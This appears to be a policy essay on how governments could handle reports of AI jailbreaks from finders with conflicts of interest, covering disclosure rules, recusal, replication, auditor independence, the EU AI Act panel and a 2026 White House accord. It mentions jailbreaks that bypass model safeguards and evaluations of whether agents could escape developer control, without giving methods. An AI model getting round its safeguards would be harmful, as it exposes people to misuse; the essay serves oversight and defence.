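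An agreement among AI companies to keep quiet about each other's failures would be harder to defend, and it would deprive officials of reports from those best able to find them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If members could report each other's flaws only to that body, the government would not receive the reports that their rivalry might otherwise encourage.

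## Conflict-of-interest rules and how they would route a report

An agency can use a warning from a rival or an investor if it knows what the source stands to gain and can check the facts. Conflict-of-interest rules can help with both, but each has drawbacks, and most leave gaps that a determined company could exploit.

### Declaring stakes

A finder could attach a short declaration to its report, listing its investments in the developer, its contracts with it, any competing products and any bets on share prices. Officials would then know when the finder had a financial interest. An individual could complete the declaration in minutes, but a company the size of Amazon might need days to trace every relevant contract, so it should list the main ones at once and add the rest later. A company could avoid declaring anything by having a contractor or a friendly academic send the report, so the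 declaration should also state who paid for the research and who saw the results in advance.

Disclosure can also make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment with 147 Carnegie Mellon University students. Estimators guessed the value of jars of coins they saw briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jars closely and suggested a figure. The experimenters paid some advisers when the estimator guessed accurately and others when the estimator guessed high. They told only some estimators that their adviser was paid for high guesses.

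| What the adviser earned money for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, and the estimator did not know | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, and the estimator knew | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Advisers exaggerated by another $4 when their conflict was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by $2.67 more than those who didn't, which was too little to cancel the extra exaggeration. The researchers suggest that advisers inflated their figures because they expected estimators to discount them, and that they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

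In the experiment, the students played for small sums and had no reputation to protect, and the estimators could not open the jars. By contrast, a government tester can run a reported jailbreak, and a company that exaggerates will probably have to deal with the same agency again. The experiment is therefore a good argument against accepting a declaration without checking the report, but a weak argument against asking for a declaration.

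Experts may make the opposite mistake and dismiss good work because of its source. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) asked American doctors to judge summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when the summary named a drug company as the funder as when it named the National Institutes of Health. This drop was about the same for rigorous trials as for weak ones. Officials might similarly dismiss a careful report if they read that it came from a competitor.

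An agency could reduce both errors by keeping the finder's conflict-of-interest declaration from the people who run the tests. The official who plans the tests would read it and order wider checks if the finder had a reason to pick alarming examples. The testers would see only the method and the tasks. They might guess who sent the report, but they would have less reason to go easy on it or to look for faults.

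A duty to declare conflicts of interest can also lead people to avoid them. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could turn down a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. A hired tester can refuse shares in a developer, but a company with billions of dollars invested in one can't easily sell its stake before reporting a jailbreak.

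### Recusal and lobbying

A recusal rule like the one in federal biology policy would let the finder explain its evidence but bar it from grading the severity or choosing the response. The agency would lose some expertise, since the people who found the jailbreak may understand it best.

*Frontier AI Auditing* addresses the shortage of experts by setting different conflict-of-interest rules for different roles. The lead auditor should own no shares directly in the company being audited, while other team members may own some if they disclose them. A former employee who left too recently to lead an audit could still do a narrow technical task. It acknowledges that a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work, and suggests requiring lead auditors to sign their findings. Signing gives lead auditors a reason to check the work, but it doesn't reveal who did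 it.

Officials also have stakes, and American law already covers most of them. 18 USC 208 makes it a crime for a federal employee to take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child or a company that is discussing a job with them. Regulations exempt small holdings, including up to $15,000 in the publicly traded companies that a particular matter involves. The law does not apply to the President, who, according to Quartz, personally authorised the restriction on Fable 5.

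A bar on lobbying would go further than recusal. The finder could send its evidence and answer technical questions, but could not press officials to suspend a product. This would keep a chief executive's phone call from outweighing the test results. It would also deprive officials of useful information, because a cloud host knows which hospitals and banks would lose service if the government shut a model down.

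American courts would probably strike down such a bar if Congress applied it to everyone. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, even for selfish reasons. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not forbid railway companies to campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, even though they wanted to harm their competitors.

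The government has more freedom to control its own officials. The Federal Communications Commission lets companies discuss many pending decisions with its staff but requires them to file a summary of what they said, normally within two business days. If the White House had a similar rule, the public might know the names of the five or more companies that called officials about Fable 5, and Anthropic could have answered them. Parts of the summaries would have to stay secret while a jailbreak still worked. Companies could avoid the rule by briefing journalists or asking a trade association to call, though the association would then have to file a summary of its call.

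### Trading bans and equal treatment

A trading ban would stop finders from buying or selling affected shares until the public knew about the problem. It would have prevented the arrangement in which MedSec earned more the further St. Jude's shares fell. But the prospect of that profit helped fund research that found real flaws. A ban could therefore reduce exaggerated reports, but it could also reduce discoveries unless bounties or public grants replaced the money.

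Finders could also trade in a different company. In 2024 a federal jury found Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, liable for insider trading. After learning that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation, he had bought options in another drug company, Incyte, whose shares were likely to rise on the news. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in June 2026, so someone who expected the government to act against it would have had to trade in companies such as Amazon or Google, which had invested in it. A ban should therefore cover trading in the developer's investors and close competitors, and forbid passing the information to someone else who trades. Even a broad ban would not cover a stake that the finder bought years earlier and still holds.

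A company that tests both its own models and other developers' could instead publish one policy for all of them, as Google's Project Zero does for software. The policy would set how severe a jailbreak must be before the company reports it to a government, and how much time the developer gets first. The company would then have to report its own failures on the same terms as a rival's. It would lose some freedom to handle unusual cases, and its lawyers may dislike a written promise that a competitor can cite against it.

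Companies could most easily get around such a policy by testing competitors' models harder than their own. Publishing how many hours they spent testing each developer's models would make unequal treatment visible without banning it. They could also promise to try every jailbreak on their own models before reporting it. A company that found the same serious flaw in a rival's product and its own would then have to report both or break its promise.

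### Replication and the right of reply

Independent replication tests the claim directly, so it protects officials against both invented and exaggerated findings. The agency should choose the testers, because a finder that picks a friendly laboratory and supplies the test questions can get its result confirmed without an independent check. The agency should also write down in advance what result would count as confirmation. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this practice, called pre-registration, because it stops testers from changing the criteria after they have seen the results.

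Replication takes time and may require access to sensitive parts of a model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, identify seven kinds of security risk from giving outsiders access, including model theft, accidental exposure and the spread of methods for bypassing safeguards. They find that developers restrict access because of these risks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. The project was supported by Google, which as a developer has an interest in keeping access narrow, but Hurel and colleagues consulted evaluators and security specialists as well as AI companies.

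A developer could block a replication by refusing access. *Frontier AI Auditing* adopts a rule from financial auditing that the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if the company refuses without good reason. The agency could test most jailbreaks on the public product, so the rule would matter mainly for claims that only internal records could settle, such as an allegation that a developer had seen the same failure before release.

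The developer should also have a right of reply before officials decide. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let a company correct factual errors, supply missing context and respond to preliminary conclusions, and would keep its objections and the auditor's answers in the final record. With a few days to reply, Anthropic could have shown officials its comparison with other models before they acted.

Waiting for the developer's reply gives it time to tamper with the evidence, though. The developer could block the exact prompts in the report, leave the wider weakness open, and then truthfully say that nobody can reproduce the finding. To prevent this, it should keep the original version available to government testers while releasing the patched version to the public. The reply should also have a short deadline, perhaps two days for a serious jailbreak, after which officials can decide without it.

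### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with the state regulator to change this system for 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random.

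The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accurate readings. The other 240 factories kept the old system, and engineers checked some of their readings too.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59%. Many reported readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a factory from the middle of the range to cleaner than about 58% of factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

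The experiment was large and randomized, so the reforms very likely caused the difference. But the researchers introduced the main changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. A government that adopted only one of these changes for AI might see much less improvement.

Pollution is also easier to audit than a safeguard. An engineer can measure the particulates in a chimney and compare them with a legal limit, while two competent testers may disagree about how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign at random, but *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialised organisations evaluating the safety of advanced AI have only a few hundred full-time staff in total, and some cover only one kind of risk. An agency could still choose at random among the two or three qualified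 organisations, which would at least stop the developer from choosing the most lenient one.

The factories cut pollution partly because a regulator could punish them. An honest AI audit that goes only to the company may change less.

### Evaluators' own rules

METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI agents could escape their developers' control, has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use large amounts of free model access, and it promises to disclose conflicts that it has not removed. Free access is worth a lot to an organisation that runs models all day, and a developer could withdraw it, so METR may still feel some pressure to stay on good terms with developers.

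Refusing AI companies' money makes it harder for evaluators to hire. METR's founder, Barnes, explains that it must compete with those companies for staff who can understand increasingly complex safety arguments. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as they do in established industries. Fees could support many more evaluators than donations can, but an evaluator that depends on fees has more reason to please its clients.

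*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests limiting the share of an auditor's income that comes from any one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. An auditor that worked only for six AI companies and earned the same from each would get about 17% of its income from each, above both limits. The paper concedes that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also have other kinds of client. It also discusses having insurers or regulators pay for audits, or funding them through an industry-wide levy. An insurer wants an accurate estimate of the risk because it must pay for the harm, but it may care little about damage that its policy excludes.

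Evaluators can make their work easier to judge even without common standards. The US telecommunications agency NTIA recommends that auditors disclose which methods they chose and what criteria they use for independence. An agency that received an auditor's report could then see whether "independent" meant no payment, a capped payment or only a separate office.

### The EU's scientific panel

In the EU, a scientific panel of up to 60 experts appointed by the European Commission sits between finders and officials. Article 68 of the AI Act requires panel members to be independent of AI companies, declare their interests, and take instructions from no one.

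Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The alert must give the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the developer. The Commission does not have to act on it.

A finder with a commercial stake, such as a rival company, could send its evidence to a panel of people without one, who would decide whether officials should receive a formal warning. This is close to a recusal rule, because the finder provides the evidence but doesn't judge whether it justifies a warning. The agency could then still receive a true warning that began with a biased source.

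But outsiders can't require the panel to send an alert. Its members also have other jobs, so a full discussion could take too long when a jailbreak is already spreading. The independence rule excludes people who work at AI companies, who often know the models best. The AI Office has to handle borderline cases individually, such as a professor whose university receives a grant from a developer.

### The White House accord

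In the United States, the nearest thing to a national audit rule is a voluntary promise. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have four layers of protection:

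1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

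The accord creates no legal duty. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called it "morally binding" and that its text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. They also said they would "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

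Each AI company hires its own auditor, and nothing announced so far provides for anyone else to pay. The same arrangement failed in Gujarat, where random assignment of auditors, a central fund to pay them and repeat measurements improved the audits. The AI audits have none of these safeguards. AI companies have more to lose from a public scandal than an obscure factory does, so their auditors may be more careful. But a developer can still choose the firm that asks the fewest questions, and that firm will want to keep the contract.

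Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord also does not say who is qualified to audit, what counts as "independent" or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's safeguards and then judge them, or agree to leave the most dangerous risks out of the audit. Desai wants auditors to disclose commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria and accept outside reviews of their work.

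Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, likewise argues that standards would protect careful firms from cheaper, careless ones. Both writers work for companies that sell audits and could profit from rules that exclude less qualified competitors. Their complaint is still correct, because the accord plainly has no such definitions.

None of the four layers provides a way for the auditor to report to the government. Reports go to the company's board committee, so whether an auditor may tell an agency about a dangerous jailbreak depends on the auditor's contract. The signers could fix this before the December deadline by adding one clause that permits such reports. Amazon did not sign, so the accord would not apply to it as a developer. The accord also has no rules for companies that find problems in each other's models.

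Financial auditors in the United States already have a suitable rule. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor that finds a likely illegal act must tell the company's managers and make sure its audit committee knows. If the matter is serious and the managers do not deal with it, the auditor reports to the full board. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission and give the auditor proof. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send its report to the Commission by the end of the next business day, even if it resigns.

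An AI version could apply to safeguard failures above a set severity, whether or not they were illegal. The developer would get the first chance to fix the problem and report it to the agency, and the auditor would have to report it only if the developer did not. An auditor might avoid this duty by grading every problem just below the threshold, as auditors in Gujarat did with pollution readings. The agency would therefore need to recheck a random sample of the grades.

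### Three routes for four finders

A finder can report to the developer first, to the government first, or to both at once through a coordinator. The right choice depends partly on what the finder would gain by staying silent or raising an alarm.

| Finder | Developer first | Government first | Both at once through a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | The flaw may get fixed quickly, but the developer can ignore the report or close the rival's account | The rival can shape officials' views before the developer replies | Both receive the same evidence, so this is the best route for serious findings |
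| Investor that hosts the model | Existing contacts make this fast, but both companies may prefer silence | The host protects itself from blame but may set off a response it did not expect | Neither company can quietly drop the matter, so this is the best route for serious findings |
| Bounty hunter | Protects the reward and the legal permission to test, but a non-disclosure agreement may then block a report to government | May cost the hunter the reward and lead to a lawsuit | Best if the bounty's terms allow it; the coordinator can record who reported first |
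| Paid auditor | Best for most findings, if the auditor must pass on serious ones that the developer does not | Developers may stop sharing information | Useful when the developer disputes a serious finding |

Anyone who finds a minor jailbreak, such as one that makes a chatbot swear, should normally report it only to the developer. Governments have no use for these reports, and a flood of them would delay the serious ones. Because the finder has to make the first guess about severity, a published threshold should err on the side of reporting to the government. It would cover, for example, any universal jailbreak for weapons work and a narrow one that produced a working attack on a hospital or power grid.

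Sending serious findings through a coordinator limits what a rival or investor can gain by choosing whom to tell. The coordinator would send the same document to the developer and the agency, attach the finder's declaration and start the time limit for a reply. The developer would therefore know what the agency had been told.

A coordinator's store of unfixed jailbreaks would attract thieves, and developers that fund the coordinator may pressure it. No coordinator yet does this whole job for AI. Until one does, a finder could send one email to both the developer and the agency, which is less secure but gives them the same facts.

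Bounty hunters could use this route safely only if their contracts included the exception for governments that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose and let them keep their reward if they reported. The developer might worry that hunters would demand more money by threatening to call the government. The contract could separate payment from reporting by fixing the reward in advance and excluding anyone who makes such a threat.

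### When harm is imminent

A finder should not have to wait for a coordinator, a full declaration or a second opinion when there is evidence that someone is using the method, or is about to, and serious harm is likely before the normal process could finish. The finder would instead call the developer and a government agency immediately, disclose its main conflicts of interest during the call, and send the rest of the declaration within a day.

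Evidence that a model could help an attacker is not enough, because most serious jailbreaks would meet that test. A case would qualify if, for example, a cloud host found a jailbreak while watching a customer use it to break into a water company. The host could also suspend that customer's account, which is faster than restricting the model for everyone.

Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a US judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notifying or hearing from the other side if specific facts show immediate and irreparable harm. The order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to an extension. An agency with the legal power to restrict a model could issue similar orders with a shorter limit, perhaps three days. It would choose the narrowest measure that would stop the harm, give the developer the evidence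 immediately, and have testers check the finding before the order expired.

Rivals would be tempted to call every report an emergency. An agency could discourage this by publishing, once the details were safe to release, how often each company used the exception and how many of its emergencies were real. A rival that raised several false alarms would find it harder to get a quick response, although the agency would still have to look at its next report.

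### The Amazon report under these rules

Under these rules, Amazon would have sent the same written report to Anthropic and a coordinator, and declared its investment in Anthropic, its sales of Claude, its own Nova models and its deal to supply OpenAI. Andy Jassy could still have warned the White House, but officials would have logged his call and those from the other companies, and told him to leave the choice of remedy to them. Government testers would have tried the method on harder tasks and on other models, including Nova, while Anthropic had two days to reply. No public evidence shows that an attacker was about to use the jailbreak, so the emergency exception would not have applied to Amazon's finding. If officials had separate intelligence that a China-linked group was using Mythos, they might have had grounds for a temporary order, but they would have had to give that as the reason.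 Fable 5 would probably have stayed online over that first weekend, which would have been better for defenders but worse if the method unlocked much more than Amazon's examples showed. The rules could not have stopped officials who already wanted to restrict the model for other reasons.

### Whether the rules would deter true warnings

A company that must declare its interests, log its calls and wait for testers may decide not to report at all. Its lawyers may fear that the declaration will leak, that a competitor will use it in court, or that a contract missing from it will look like a lie. The company risks little by staying silent if nobody can prove that it knew, but the public could lose its only warning of a real danger.

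A conflict of interest should affect how officials verify a report, not whether they accept it. Competitors and part-owners of the developer could still report. Officials would run more tests on a rival's report, using tasks the rival did not choose. If a declaration of interests were incomplete, they would ask questions instead of rejecting the report. Independent researchers with no commercial stake would have almost nothing to declare. People who fear retaliation could give their names only to the coordinator.

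This reply is weakest when testers are scarce. If an agency receives fifty reports a week and can check only ten, the reports that need the most checking may wait the longest. The rules would then allow the rival's warning, but nobody would read it in time. The agency could reserve some testing time for reports from finders with conflicts of interest, or charge large companies for the checks, but both would need more staff than the American testing centre can afford on its present budget.

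Some warnings can't be verified by running a prompt. An investor might learn in a private meeting that a developer had ignored an alarming internal test. The agency would have to ask the developer for its records. If it had no power to demand them, it would have to decide whom to believe, and the investor's stake would then affect whether officials accepted the report.

Even when others replicate a finding perfectly, someone still has to judge how severe it is, and a finder with a stake in that judgement can influence it through public statements and friendly experts.

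Nobody appears to have measured how many true warnings about AI such rules would deter. An agency could try them first on companies that already have lawyers and compliance staff, and compare the number of confirmed findings before and after. A fall could mean that the rules were deterring reports or that safeguards had improved. The agency could help to tell which by having its own testers look for jailbreaks and counting how many of those they found had already been reported.
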